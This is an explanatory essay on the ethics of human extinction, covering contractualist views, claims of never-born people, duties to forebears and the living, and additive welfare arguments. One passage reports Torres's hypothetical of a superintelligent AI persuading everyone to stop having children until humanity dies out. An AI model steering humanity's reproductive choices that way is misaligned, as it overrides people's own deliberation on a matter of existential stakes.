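In Feinberg's example, everyone alive joins the agreement, but babies can't agree to anything. They would also grow old with nobody younger to produce food or care for the sick. *Could There Ever Be a Duty to Have Children?* (2015) defends a collective responsibility to have enough children to spare future people great harm from depopulation. It argues that if people voluntarily stopped having children, states could legitimately offer incentives and perhaps use coercion, though there would be significant moral objections to coercion. Narveson likewise allows that there might be a duty to have children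 if the existing population would otherwise suffer.

These duties fit the view that extinction wrongs only those who live through it, because people would owe them to those already alive. In practice, they could keep humanity going for a long time, since each generation born to support its elders would later need support itself. But the decline might also be bearable if each generation were smaller than the last. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that having children is wrong, suggests that creating some new people might be justified to make the decline bearable, and calls the result "phased extinction". If the people in Parfit's thousand-year case were all adults when they chose, and could look after themselves to the end, nobody could complain of being left without support.

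Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. Torres holds an "equivalence view", on which extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct is bad. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad if it caused suffering or early death, but equivalence theorists think nothing else would make it bad. On this view, each death in a catastrophe would make it worse, but the last death would be no worse for also ending the species.

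Extinction can still be a serious matter on this view. Torres thinks violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible, partly because people could not comfort one another, as they usually do in a disaster, with the thought that it isn't the end of the world. They might suffer a despair that other disasters do not cause. But Torres thinks equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection if a superintelligent AI used good arguments, without coercion, to convince everyone to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years.

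Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a related position, on which extinction in itself makes things neither better nor worse, and what matters is that we do the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. Finneron-Burns's conclusion is weaker than either position because it concerns only whether extinction would be wrong. She could accept that a world without people would be worse and still deny that anyone had done wrong in bringing it about.

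### Bad without being wrong

Many people will feel that ending humanity would be wrong even if everyone agreed to it. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". If he was right, a theory on which nothing is wrong in Parfit's thousand-year case leaves out something important.

Finneron-Burns replies that contractualism was never meant to cover all of morality. Scanlon offers an account of what we owe to each other and allows that there may be other moral principles. She accepts that extinction everyone agreed to might be impersonally bad, because it would prevent happy lives and destroy the only intelligent life we know of, and that we could regret it for that reason. But she does not see what we would gain by calling it wrong as well as bad. She says the same of extinction caused by an asteroid that nobody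 could have stopped.

Nobody chooses the asteroid strike, so it makes no sense to ask whether anyone ought to have chosen differently, but the thousand-year people do make a choice. If ending human history would be bad, that seems to give them a reason against it, and they need to know whether that reason outweighs their wish for longer lives. They can't settle this using contractualism as Finneron-Burns presents it, because it excludes impersonal reasons from the start. Her argument therefore supports the claim that they would wrong nobody. To conclude that they would do nothing wrong at all, she would also need the No Complainants Claim, which she leaves undefended by allowing that morality may contain principles beyond what we owe to each other.

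## The view that people who are never born have claims

Under the No Complainants Claim, every wrong needs a victim who exists at some time. Someone could accept that every wrong needs a victim but deny that the victim must ever exist. Bea and Cora would then have claims on Ada even if she had neither of them, and the people who would have carried on human history would have claims on those who ended it. This is the only view on which a duty owed to future people could itself condemn a future without people. Its defenders start from a more modest idea about benefits.

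### Good for someone but not better for her

Parfit thinks Ada can benefit her child Bea by giving her a good life. Many people disagree, because they think a benefit has to leave someone better off than she would otherwise have been, and without Ada's choice there would have been no Bea to be worse off. Parfit grants that some goodness is entirely comparative. For example, nobody can tell how good a sports team is without knowing how it does against other teams. But friendship is good in itself, even though having friends is also better than having none. Parfit thinks most good things in life are like friendship, so Bea's life is good for her even though never existing would not have been worse for her.

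Parfit follows Jeff McMahan in calling this an existential benefit. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, contrasts existential benefits with ordinary ones, which go to people who exist or will exist whatever we do. Bykvist (2007), in *The benefits of coming into existence*, had already argued that by creating people, we can create things that are good or bad for them, but cannot make them better or worse off than if we had not created them. He holds that nothing has even neutral value for someone who doesn't exist, which is a reason to write Ω rather than 0 in Ada's table.

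The idea is easier to accept for bad lives. Suppose a child would have fifty years of suffering. We can say that his life would be bad for him and that never existing would not be bad for him. We need not say that never existing would have been better for him, which sounds wrong because it suggests he would have been there to enjoy the relief. Parfit adds that we would clearly harm an existing person if we filled his life with suffering, and that creating someone with such a life would be no less bad for that person. If creating people can harm them, he sees no plausible way to deny that it can also benefit them. We may have stronger reasons not to harm people than to benefit them, but he regards this as a difference of degree.

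### The wide person-affecting principle

Parfit once thought that only an impersonal principle such as Q could explain why Clare should wait to conceive. He later called this a bad mistake and proposed the Wide Principle. Under this principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it is less good for people, meaning that it benefits the people who exist in it less than the other outcome would have benefited the people who would have existed instead. Clare's first possible child would live forty years and the second would live eighty, so conceiving now would be less good for people, although it would be worse for nobody.

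Unlike Q, the Wide Principle applies even when the outcomes contain different numbers of people. It also counts people whom narrower comparisons leave out. In one of Parfit's cases, Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50 in the first outcome, while Kate lives to 60 and a third woman to 25 in the second. If we ask only who is worse off, the second outcome comes out better, because Kate is the only person in both and she gains ten years, but this leaves out Mary's 70 years.

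When two possible populations differ in size, people in one can benefit more either together, because the sum of benefits is greater, or individually, because each person gets more. Parfit thinks both matter. He compares a million people at level 1,000 with a hundred billion people at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times the total, but each person in it gets a thousandth as much, and he thinks it would be plausible to judge the smaller population better.

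Ada's table is less extreme. Conserve gives people nearly twice the total that No Children does. Parfit explains "benefiting each person more" only for outcomes in which everyone is equally well off, but if we use the average instead, No Children is slightly ahead. He finds it plausible that much greater benefits to all outweigh slightly greater benefits to each, and on that basis Conserve is better. He treats the thousand-year case as a larger case of the same kind. He concludes that choosing the long lives would be wrong, because they would benefit the people who lived them far less than humanity's survival would benefit the very many people who would come later.

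### Turning benefits into claims

The Wide Principle ranks outcomes, but an outcome can be worse without anyone having a claim against it. Beard and Kaczmarek try to show that there is such a claim, using a kind of argument they credit to Bykvist. Finneron-Burns concludes that nobody would bear a burden if Ada followed a principle permitting No Children. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that avoiding burdens is at most half of what people have an interest in, and that contractualists should also ask who would miss out on a benefit.

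Beard and Kaczmarek look to the outcome Ada rejected for a person who could object. Under Conserve, Bea exists, has a life at 8 and is glad of it. Her reasons in that outcome count against a principle under which she never exists. The objection rests on what is good for Bea, so it respects Scanlon's ban on impersonal values. In the cases contractualists usually discuss, the same people exist whatever we do, and it makes little difference whether we count burdens or missed benefits. Beard and Kaczmarek therefore think that contractualism doesn't settle which of the two to count.

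They also partly accept that existence is not itself an interest. Bea's interest is in the kind of life she would have. A child whose life would be miserable has an interest in our not creating him, and nobody has an interest in either having or avoiding a life at the neutral level.

Beard and Kaczmarek disagree with Frick about the support for the intuition of neutrality. When we judge road safety, we ignore the descendants of the people we save, but we ignore those with bad lives as well as those with good ones, and neutrality covers only the good ones. They think a better explanation is that we have almost no idea how those lives will go. When we know more, as with genetic screening to prevent disability, we count the effect on future lives. The screening example is weaker than they suppose, because someone who is neutral about adding people can still care how well off the people who come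 to exist will be. They also don't answer Frick's comparison with making promises. If our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existence, as he argues, there are no existential claims. Beard and Kaczmarek establish only that contractualism and the intuition of neutrality do not by themselves exclude such claims. They don't say that a contractualist has to accept them.

They go too far in claiming that failing to create someone is bad for her and a kind of harm. Parfit, on whom they rely, says that never existing could not even be bad for us. They don't need their stronger claim, because their argument can rest on the good that Bea misses.

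### How much such claims weigh

Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that existing people's claims to be made better off might take priority over existential claims, even when the existential benefit is huge. McMahan offers a reason for such a priority. Suppose we could either give twenty more years to a future person who will exist whatever we do, or ensure that someone who lives to 80 is born instead of someone else who lives to 60. If we choose the second, the person who will exist either way can bitterly reflect that he dies twenty years earlier than he might have, whereas if we choose the first, nobody can have such a thought.

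Parfit would not allow this priority to affect which outcome is better. If existential benefits made outcomes better by less than ordinary ones do, the ranking in his case of Tom, Dick and Harry would again be circular. But he finds it plausible that we ought sometimes to give existing people lesser benefits even though this makes things go worse, much as we ought to save our own children rather than a greater number of strangers' children. Claims concern what we ought to do, so Beard and Kaczmarek can give existential claims less weight without changing which outcome is better. Parfit also warns that if every generation favoured itself, together they might wreck the Earth.

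The next table shows how much of each person's claim goes unmet. For Ada, this is how far she falls short of the 7 she could have had. For Bea and Cora, it is the value of the whole life each misses. A 0 means that the person gets everything she could have had.

| Option | Ada | Bea | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Deplete | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| No Children | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Cora has no unmet claim under Deplete, because a life at 4 was the only life she could have had. Bea, who never exists, is the one with a complaint against depleting. Under No Children, Bea and Cora both have unmet claims, although Ada could never have met both.

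Suppose we compare claims one at a time, as contractualists do, and look for the option whose largest unmet claim is smallest. If existential claims have full weight, the largest unmet claim is 4 under Conserve and 8 under either of the other options, so Ada should conserve. At half weight, it is 2 under Conserve and 4 under the others, so she should still conserve. Below a quarter, Bea's 8 counts for less than the 2 that Ada gives up by conserving, and the objection to No Children fails. The conclusion therefore depends on how much weaker existential claims are, and Beard and Kaczmarek give no figure.

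### Can never existing be worse for anyone?

John Broome argues that it can't be better for a person to live than never to have lived. If it were, then never living would have been worse for her, but "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". Parfit and Bykvist avoid this objection by claiming only that existence can be good for someone. Others, including Holtug (2001) in *On the value of coming into existence*, argue that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing.

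Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, think Broome's argument fails because it assumes that if one state of affairs is better for a person than another, this would still be true if the other came about. "Better for" relates two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract, so we can compare them even if they never come about, but a person is concrete and has to exist for the relation to hold. If Ada conserves, Bea exists, and living is better for her than never existing. If Ada has no child, Bea doesn't exist, and nothing is better or worse for her. Broome's assumption is safe when a person exists in both states, but Bea exists in only one.

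Comparing Bea's life at 8 with her never existing seems to require a welfare level for both. Some philosophers give people who never exist a level of zero, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this makes no sense, because someone must exist to have any wellbeing. They suggest imagining a guardian angel who cares only about Bea. The angel would prefer Bea's good life to her never existing, and her never existing to a miserable life. These preferences can settle what is better for Bea without assigning a welfare level to her nonexistence.

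This answers Broome, but it gives Bea no complaint under No Children, because the comparison holds only if she exists. To rank outcomes, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz adopt Holtug's principle that one outcome can be better than another because of people who would exist in either of them. Conserve could then be better than No Children because of Bea, even if Ada has no child. They acknowledge that their view, together with some weak-looking assumptions, leads to the Repugnant Conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Counting Bea as a victim as well would require something like Holtug's further claim that not coming into existence can, in an important sense, harm a person. Bykvist denies that we can make people worse off by failing to create them.

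### Countless possible people

Almost anything we do affects who will be born, and so leaves countless possible people uncreated. Finneron-Burns objects that if each of them could reject the principle we acted on, even basic everyday activities would be wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek think this is a serious problem for anyone who treats never existing as equivalent to a neutral life, because everyone we don't create would then bear the same burden as a person forced to live a neutral life. They believe their own account avoids the problem because it treats existential claims as a different kind of claim, which can give way to the claims of existing people. They also think it would be ad hoc to exclude possible people just because their claims are hard to add up, since contractualists have difficulty weighing claims anyway.

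A further reply is that leaving a claim unmet need not wrong anyone. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two patients who need it must leave one patient's claim unmet, but she wrongs neither if she chooses fairly. Similarly, if going home by a different route means a couple conceives a different child, one possible person misses out whichever route they take, and the claims roughly balance. If Beard and Kaczmarek accepted this reply, they would have to withdraw their statement that we wrong people we do not bring into existence.

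The reply works less well for choices about how many people will exist. If Ada could have a second child and doesn't, no other possible child gains a life as a result. Only the interests of Ada and other existing people weigh against that child's claim.

### Would people have to have children?

If possible children have claims, it seems that people who don't want children would often be obliged to have them. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that many people think morality should never require this. They suggest that the procreation asymmetry may appeal to people partly because of this concern for parents' freedom, rather than because they believe possible lives don't matter. McMahan thinks there is a reason to create a happy person, but that people's reasons to do other things normally outweigh it. He takes this to suggest that the reason is relatively weak.

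McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, observes that if there is even a weak reason to create a happy person, and such reasons add up, then the reason to create some number of happy people would outweigh the reason to save an existing person's life. There would also be a moral presumption against even an early abortion, because it prevents a happy person from existing. He finds these implications very difficult to believe.

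Denying that there is any reason to create well-off people also raises a problem. McMahan asks how Bea's extra welfare could be a reason to have her rather than Cora if it is no reason to have her rather than nobody. If Ada decided on a whim to have a child, her decision would then create a reason that did not exist before. He remarks that someone with no reason to pick apples would have no reason to pick better apples rather than worse ones. Frick would answer that reasons to prefer one promise to another work in this way. In a later reply to the philosopher Christopher Belshaw, McMahan still holds that there is a moral reason to create well-off people, though it is weaker than the reason not to create people who would be equally badly off.

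Contractualists can avoid the implication about saving lives by refusing to add claims together, but then existential claims may not condemn extinction either. In Parfit's case, someone who gave up the long life to have children would lose perhaps nine hundred years. Each possible descendant would miss one life, probably a much shorter one, and has the weaker kind of claim, so no single descendant's claim outweighs that loss. Parfit condemns choosing the long life because the Wide Principle counts the combined gains of very many people. If Feinberg's ascetics strongly wished not to have children, each could similarly justify that choice to each possible child. Existential claims would still count against people who ended humanity for some trivial convenience, but that is a much narrower result than "we owe it to future generations to keep humanity going" suggests.

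A defender of this view could add the claims together and assign the resulting duty to a whole generation. As long as enough people wanted children, nobody else would need to have any. The duty would require reluctant people to have children only when humanity was about to end, which is also when that demand would be hardest to justify.

### Is the duty owed to anyone?

McMahan argues that any reason to create someone for the sake of her own wellbeing is best considered impersonal. When Ada decides whether to have Bea, there is nobody for whose sake she could act, because Bea doesn't exist yet and will exist only if Ada has her. Having Bea may turn out to be good for Bea, but McMahan thinks that giving her that good can't be Ada's reason for having her. He treats miserable lives in the same way. If we don't create a child who would suffer, there is never anyone for whom that was better, so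 the reason not to create the child is impersonal too. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating*, by contrast, argues that impersonal reasons are the wrong explanation of non-identity cases, and that reasons to benefit persons are an important part of the right one.

The reason against No Children differs from a reason to preserve a painting that nobody will see, because it comes from how good Bea's life would be for Bea. It would disappear if her life were going to be neutral. If an impersonal reason is one that doesn't come from anyone's interests, McMahan's label "impersonal" doesn't quite fit. But the reason doesn't support a directed duty either. If Ada broke a duty not to create a miserable child, there would be someone to apologise to, but if she broke a duty to create Bea, there would be nobody to apologise to because Bea would never exist.

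Ada's table also makes the possible people look more definite than they would usually be by naming them. The thousand-year people could not say which descendants they had failed to create, and vast numbers of the possible ones could never all have existed together. Perhaps the people who chose long lives acted wrongly by ignoring the good their descendants would have enjoyed, but they did not break a duty to anyone in particular.

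## The view that the duty is owed to past and present people

Nobody can say who the descendants of Parfit's thousand-year people would have been, but the thousand-year people and their ancestors are all particular people with hopes of their own. If ending humanity wrongs the living or the dead, it can be wrong even if every wrong needs a victim and people who are never born have no claims.

### Sacrifices made for posterity

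Kaczmarek and Beard argue that ending humanity would wrong our forebears, some of whom gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for those who would come after them. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. An act is wrong only if it wrongs someone.
2. If someone has made a sacrifice for a good moral purpose, we can wrong her by making that sacrifice less morally worthwhile.
3. Many of our forebears made sacrifices for the good of posterity.
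4. Human extinction would make those sacrifices less morally worthwhile.
5. So people who caused human extinction would wrong those forebears, even if everyone alive agreed to it.

The first step is the No Complainants Claim, extended to include people who used to exist. Parfit's wording seems to leave out the dead, but the extension is a small change, and Finneron-Burns already counts the dead among those who can be wronged.

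The second step is an intuition about moral worthwhileness. Suppose a firefighter dies carrying a boy out of a burning house, and the boy grows up and throws his life away on a dare. Many people would feel that he had let the firefighter down. Her act was brave whatever he does, but how much good came of her death depends partly on him. The worthwhileness must be moral, because a soldier who died defending slavery has no claim on us to bring it back.

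The argument relies on what we owe to forebears who suffered losses, not on recovering those losses, which are the same whether or not humanity continues. So it need not commit the sunk-cost fallacy.

The fourth step is harder to defend. Finneron-Burns objects that it is unclear when the benefits of a sacrifice have been realised. People who died resisting a tyrant may have wanted their grandchildren to live in freedom, and if the grandchildren did, the sacrifice has already achieved its purpose. Kaczmarek and Beard could reply that it would achieve more if later generations were free too. But those generations won't exist if humanity ends, so this reply relies on the idea that being created is a benefit. Finneron-Burns objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume, without argument, that such benefits exist and matter. Their argument was meant to work even if people who are never born have no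 claims, but it would then depend on much the same idea as the argument that they do.

In Ada's case, much depends on what a forebear wanted. Suppose she inherited her stock of resources from a grandmother who went hungry to build it up. If the grandmother wanted the family to continue, No Children defeats her purpose. If she wanted her descendants to live well, No Children may serve that purpose, because Ada is a descendant and does best under that option. The grandmother might object more strongly to Deplete, in which Ada uses up the stock and leaves Cora with a poorer life.

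Our forebears wanted many different things. Some worked for the salvation of souls or the glory of a dynasty, and some expected the world to end soon and hoped that it would. Slaves who built monuments for their masters had no say in what they gave up. Medical researchers who worked themselves to exhaustion so that people could live longer might even have welcomed the discovery in Parfit's thousand-year case. Kaczmarek and Beard need only some forebears to have sacrificed for a long human future, and some surely did. But if nobody had, their argument would give no reason against extinction. The first human generation would have wronged no forebears by having no children, though it would have cut off far more of human history than we could.

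Even if the dead have a genuine claim on us, it may be too weak. Finneron-Burns doubts that their interests could outweigh living people's control over their own bodies. Under Scanlon's test, we compare one forebear's interest in a more worthwhile sacrifice with the burden on one living person of having a child she doesn't want, and the burden seems much greater. If a couple fled a war so that their daughter could one day raise a family in safety, she may disappoint them by staying childless, but she doesn't wrong them. For a contractualist, adding more forebears wouldn't strengthen the claim. The claims of the dead therefore count mainly against people who would end humanity for some trivial gain, or who would lose little by continuing it.

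A related view bases the duty on gratitude. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) distinguishes gratitude for past sacrifices from a duty to make them worthwhile, and doubts that either helps explain why extinction would be bad. Gratitude has the advantage of depending on what we have received rather than on what our forebears hoped for, but we can be grateful for something without having to pass it on.

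### What the living stand to lose

Living people's interests are easier to identify. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that many of these interests depend on other people continuing to live after we die. He calls this continuation "the afterlife", though he doesn't believe in life after death.

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you will live a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks most people would feel profound dismay, partly because everyone they loved who was still alive would be killed. He expects that few would be indifferent because they wouldn't be there to see it, and that few would add up the joy and suffering the asteroid would prevent before deciding whether to mind.

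To remove that last factor, Scheffler uses the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early in this infertility scenario, and the people who will be missing are strangers without identities. Scheffler still finds it plausible that people would become apathetic, despair, and stop seeing the point of much of what they do. He calls this assumption the afterlife conjecture.

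Cancer research is the simplest example. A cure may be decades away, and most of its value would come from helping many people over a long time. Scheffler finds it striking how happily people now pursue goals that they expect others to reach after they are dead. This is his reply to the objection that researchers would give up merely because their goal had become unachievable. Research can still have a point if the researchers die before it succeeds, as long as they have successors. Other activities depend on the future less directly. Artists work with an audience in mind, and people take part in traditions partly to keep them going. Scheffler suggests that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might mean less to people who knew they were the last.

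Scheffler points out that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. In the infertility scenario, people live just as long, but nobody new is born. If that difference would be a catastrophe to us, he draws the surprising conclusion that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Someone might object that people would worry only about who would look after them in old age. But even if robots provided all the care they needed, Scheffler finds it incredible that they would face humanity's end calmly.

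The evidence for these reactions is thin. Scheffler concedes that he is speculating and that novelists have no special authority on the matter. He also distinguishes the claim that people would lose interest in their activities from the claim that those activities would really be worth less. Suppose an all-powerful being offered either to restore humanity's future or to give us a drug that made us falsely believe in it. Scheffler expects us to prefer the first, which suggests we think the worth of what we do depends on later people actually existing. He allows that we might be wrong about this, at least for some intellectual work.

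This difference affects who could complain. If Scheffler is right about cancer research, someone who secretly sterilised humanity would take away most of the value of a researcher's work. The researcher could be wronged even if she died believing her work would save millions. Living people would then have an objection beyond distress and loss of control over their own bodies. Sinclair thinks climate activists could use Scheffler's argument similarly, to show living people how much they themselves have to lose.

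### Would our efforts still be worthwhile?

Trisel (2004) argued against this kind of view in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, eight years before Scheffler's lectures. Trisel's main target was the philosopher Ernest Partridge, who claimed that without the idea of posterity, our lives would be "confined, empty, bleak, pointless". Trisel replied that an effort is pointless only if it has no goal or if its goal can't be reached. People can graduate, marry, travel and write books without help from later generations. Some goals don't concern people at all, and one of them, the flourishing of wild animals, might even be easier to achieve in a world without humans.

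According to Trisel, people who think humanity's end would make our efforts futile have usually raised their standards without noticing. Tolstoy once judged his work by whether he was making progress, but later he also wanted it never to be forgotten, and concluded that it had all been futile. Trisel imagines a girl in agony at the bottom of a well. Her father hears that humanity will end in two weeks and says there is no point in helping her. The people around him would be disgusted and would pull her out. Trisel adds that achievements are events, so even if everything we make disappears, it will still be true that we achieved what we did.

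These arguments work better against Partridge and Tolstoy than against Scheffler, who doesn't require anything to last forever. He accepts that relief from severe pain would matter in an infertile world, and he expects friendship to keep much of its importance there. Trisel accepts that researchers might consider their work on a vaccine wasted if nobody would be left to finish it. Scheffler and Trisel disagree mostly about how many activities are like vaccine research and how many are like rescuing the girl.

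Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, describes a case that falls between the two. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the guests won't photograph it or discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, she learns that everyone has become infertile. The same guests will see the same sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to value her work less. Timmerman argues that most people mainly pursue projects meant to affect people who already exist, and that those who don't could often switch to something equally meaningful. The lack of future generations therefore need not make most people's lives worse overall, although they might still reasonably lament it.

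If that is right, most living people have little to complain about. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, suggests basing Scheffler's conclusion on our attachment to humanity rather than our contribution to it. Someone can be attached to humanity even if all her work is for her neighbours. But attachments don't always create duties for other people. A man who loves an old cinema may be heartbroken when it closes, but the people who stopped buying tickets haven't wronged him. If there is a duty to preserve humanity for the sake of those attached to it, it presumably arises because humanity deserves the attachment. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, also asks why the afterlife matters to us. One answer is that humanity has final value, but then people's attachment isn't the fundamental reason to preserve it.

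### Distant and contented extinction

Frick points out that this kind of concern weakens the further away humanity's end is. If humanity will end in two thousand years, today's cancer researchers can still save enormous numbers of people, and their work is hardly less worthwhile than if humanity had three thousand years left. Scheffler accepts that a distant end leaves us fairly calm. He recalls the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding. We seem to need humanity to last for a healthy and indefinitely long time after us, but not forever. Scheffler suspects we don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters.

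A defender of the view could answer that each generation needs only the next few. We may have little at stake in the fortieth century, but people in the thirty-ninth will have a great deal, and anyone who ends humanity then will wrong them. This is a good reply if the last generations are like us, but it fails if they no longer want successors.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a drug that would make everyone infertile but so happy that they wouldn't mind having no children. If everyone takes it, humanity ends with a contented last generation. People who take it can know what will happen, whereas Scheffler's drug creates a false belief about the future. The last generation's cancer research might still lose much of its value, but they could turn to ice sculpture and friendship, as Timmerman suggests, and perhaps lose very little.

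If we owe it to the living to give them successors, they can also release one another from that duty, just as a creditor can cancel a debt. So a view on which the duty is owed only to people now alive can't condemn an extinction that they all freely choose. If everyone in Glover's case is an adult who agrees to take the drug, the dead may be the only people left with a complaint, since they can't consent. Whether taking the drug is wrong would then depend on whether the sacrifices of the dead give them a claim strong enough to forbid it.

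### Unfinished business

Another reason for humanity to continue, which doesn't depend on what living people want, is to complete the long-term endeavours it has begun. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought for this reason that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon". He regarded this as a personal preference, but Knutzen tries to turn it into a reason that other people could share.

Only some projects can supply such a reason. In Knutzen's account, science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and people can get closer to it. Art has no obvious goal. Picasso reportedly said after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux that "we have learned nothing in twelve thousand years". It may be valuable to keep making art, but it makes no sense to ask how close we are to finishing it. Knutzen calls the value of keeping something going perpetuation-value and the value of moving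 towards a worthwhile goal progress-value. The argument from unfinished business relies only on progress-value. He thinks Scheffler's account is mostly about preserving what people already care about, which a culture that never changed could do.

Knutzen holds that a goal has to be worth reaching, because having started something is not in itself a reason to finish it. Knutzen also denies that justice gives us a reason to keep humanity going. We must make sure that people don't go hungry, but we have no reason to create people so that they can be fed. This resembles Frick's point about justice, but Knutzen thinks some of our other goals are different. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, for example, might be a reason for humanity to continue.

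One could object that knowledge is valuable only because it improves people's lives. Knutzen thinks it would be meaningful for people to find a unified theory of the physical forces even if future discoveries made nobody better off. If he is right, we might sometimes prefer a shorter future in which humanity fulfils its potential to a longer one with more total welfare but little progress. Critics may reply that such progress is like a chain of lights in a beautiful pattern that nobody will ever see. Knutzen has some sympathy with this worry, but answers that people can take part in science, care about it and find meaning in it. He admits that this is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks only welfare matters.

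The argument would also give no reason against extinction if humanity had never begun any projects of this kind, or if it one day completed all the worthwhile ones. Knutzen accepts this, because he is describing one of several things that could make extinction bad. Even while such projects remain unfinished, the argument may not settle particular cases. The thousand-year people would have a very long time to work on science, and if they could take it as far as anyone can, they would not leave it unfinished. AI systems might also be able to complete it.

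Leaving humanity's projects unfinished doesn't clearly wrong anyone either. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they never see. A runner who quits halfway seems to let down those who ran before her, which suggests a duty to past scientists much like the one Kaczmarek and Beard defend. But Knutzen doesn't base his argument on such a duty, and he thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to care about humanity's future achievements mainly because we contributed to them. For him, what matters is that someone continues the work, no matter who, and this is an impersonal reason to want humanity to continue.

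## The view that losing future lives is bad though bad for no one

Knutzen's reason for wanting humanity to continue depends on projects that people have begun and might finish. A simpler impersonal reason is that many more people will live if humanity continues, and their lives may be good. The first human generation would have had this reason too, even though it had no projects to finish and no forebears to disappoint.

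### Celibacy and two wars

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick says that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime "from a Utilitarian point of view", judging it by its effect on happiness (Sidgwick, 1907). The verdict would hold even if everyone alive enjoyed a contented old age, because the refusal would still end human happiness. Sidgwick adds that the verdict relies on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals.

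Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit believed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. What has happened so far is therefore a tiny fraction of civilisation's possible history, and the second war would rule out the rest, which the survivors of the first war could still have.

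Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. Others, who care little about total happiness, would regret the loss of future achievements in science, the arts and the struggle for a just world, much as Knutzen does. Only the utilitarians' reason depends on how many people would live.

### The argument from additional lives

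Their reason can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. If humanity survives, future people's lives will on the whole be worth living.
2. Other things being equal, the world is better if an additional person lives a life worth living.
3. The more such lives there are, the better.
4. If humanity survives, there could be an enormous number of them.
5. We have a moral reason to bring about better outcomes, and the more is at stake, the stronger it is.

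It follows that we have a very strong moral reason to keep humanity going, even if ending it would be worse for nobody.

Gregory Kavka supported the first premise by pointing out that most people, including many who live in hardship, think their lives are worth living. This is good evidence about lives so far, but it supports the premise only if later lives are not much worse. Wanting to go on living also shows at most that a life is worth continuing, and some philosophers think a life could be worth continuing without having been worth starting. The second premise contradicts the intuition of neutrality, so anyone who accepts Frick's account of our reasons will reject it.

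To support the fourth premise, we need an estimate of how many people there could be. The astronomer Sagan (1983) gave one when writing about the climatic effects of nuclear war. He supposed that the population stayed the same, people lived for about 100 years, and humanity lasted ten million years, roughly typical for a successful species. Ten million years is 100,000 lifetimes, and the population at the time was a little under five billion, which gives about 500 trillion people still to come. Some people had argued that a war killing everyone would be only about ten times worse than one killing several hundred million. Sagan replied that the stakes are a million times greater if we count the people who would never be born.

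The result depends heavily on his assumptions. If humanity lasted for Parfit's billion years, the same calculation would give 50,000 trillion people. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of at least 10,000 trillion lives, which Bostrom considers conservative.

These are estimates of how many people could live, so we have to discount them by the chance that humanity will last that long. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance of Sagan's future amounts to 500 billion expected lives, about sixty times the number of people alive today.

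Mogensen considers the objection that surviving one catastrophe would only delay extinction, because whatever nearly killed everyone would probably kill the survivors soon afterwards. A similar puzzle arises when a young woman steps in front of a bus and dies. If she had survived the crash, she might have died of her injuries a few weeks later, but few people would conclude that her death deprived her of only those weeks. The objection matters more when we decide what to do, because if humanity faces many serious dangers, removing one adds far fewer expected lives than Sagan's total suggests.

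### A duty that concerns future people but is not owed to them

Adding up welfare gives Ada the reason against No Children that most answers to the non-identity problem could not provide. Compared with Conserve, No Children gives Ada 2 more but leaves out a life worth 8. Its total is also lower than Deplete's, by 7 to 10, and would still be lower if Cora's life were worth only 2. No Children therefore ranks last, even though it deprives no one who exists of that life. On this view, having descendants who are badly off can be better than having none, so long as their lives are worth living.

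Consent also matters less. The people in Glover's case could release one another from a duty to keep humanity going, but nobody can waive a duty that isn't owed to anyone. Even if no one in the contented last generation objects to anything they did, the good lives that could have followed theirs are still missing.

Similarly, Ada may act wrongly if she chooses No Children, but she wrongs neither Bea nor Cora. Her duty concerns future people, since their welfare is the reason for it, but she doesn't owe it to them. It resembles Feinberg's example of a duty to look after the Taj Mahal, except that the value at stake is that of people's lives. Strictly speaking, anyone who defends humanity's survival on this basis should say that we ought to ensure there are future generations, not that we owe it to them.

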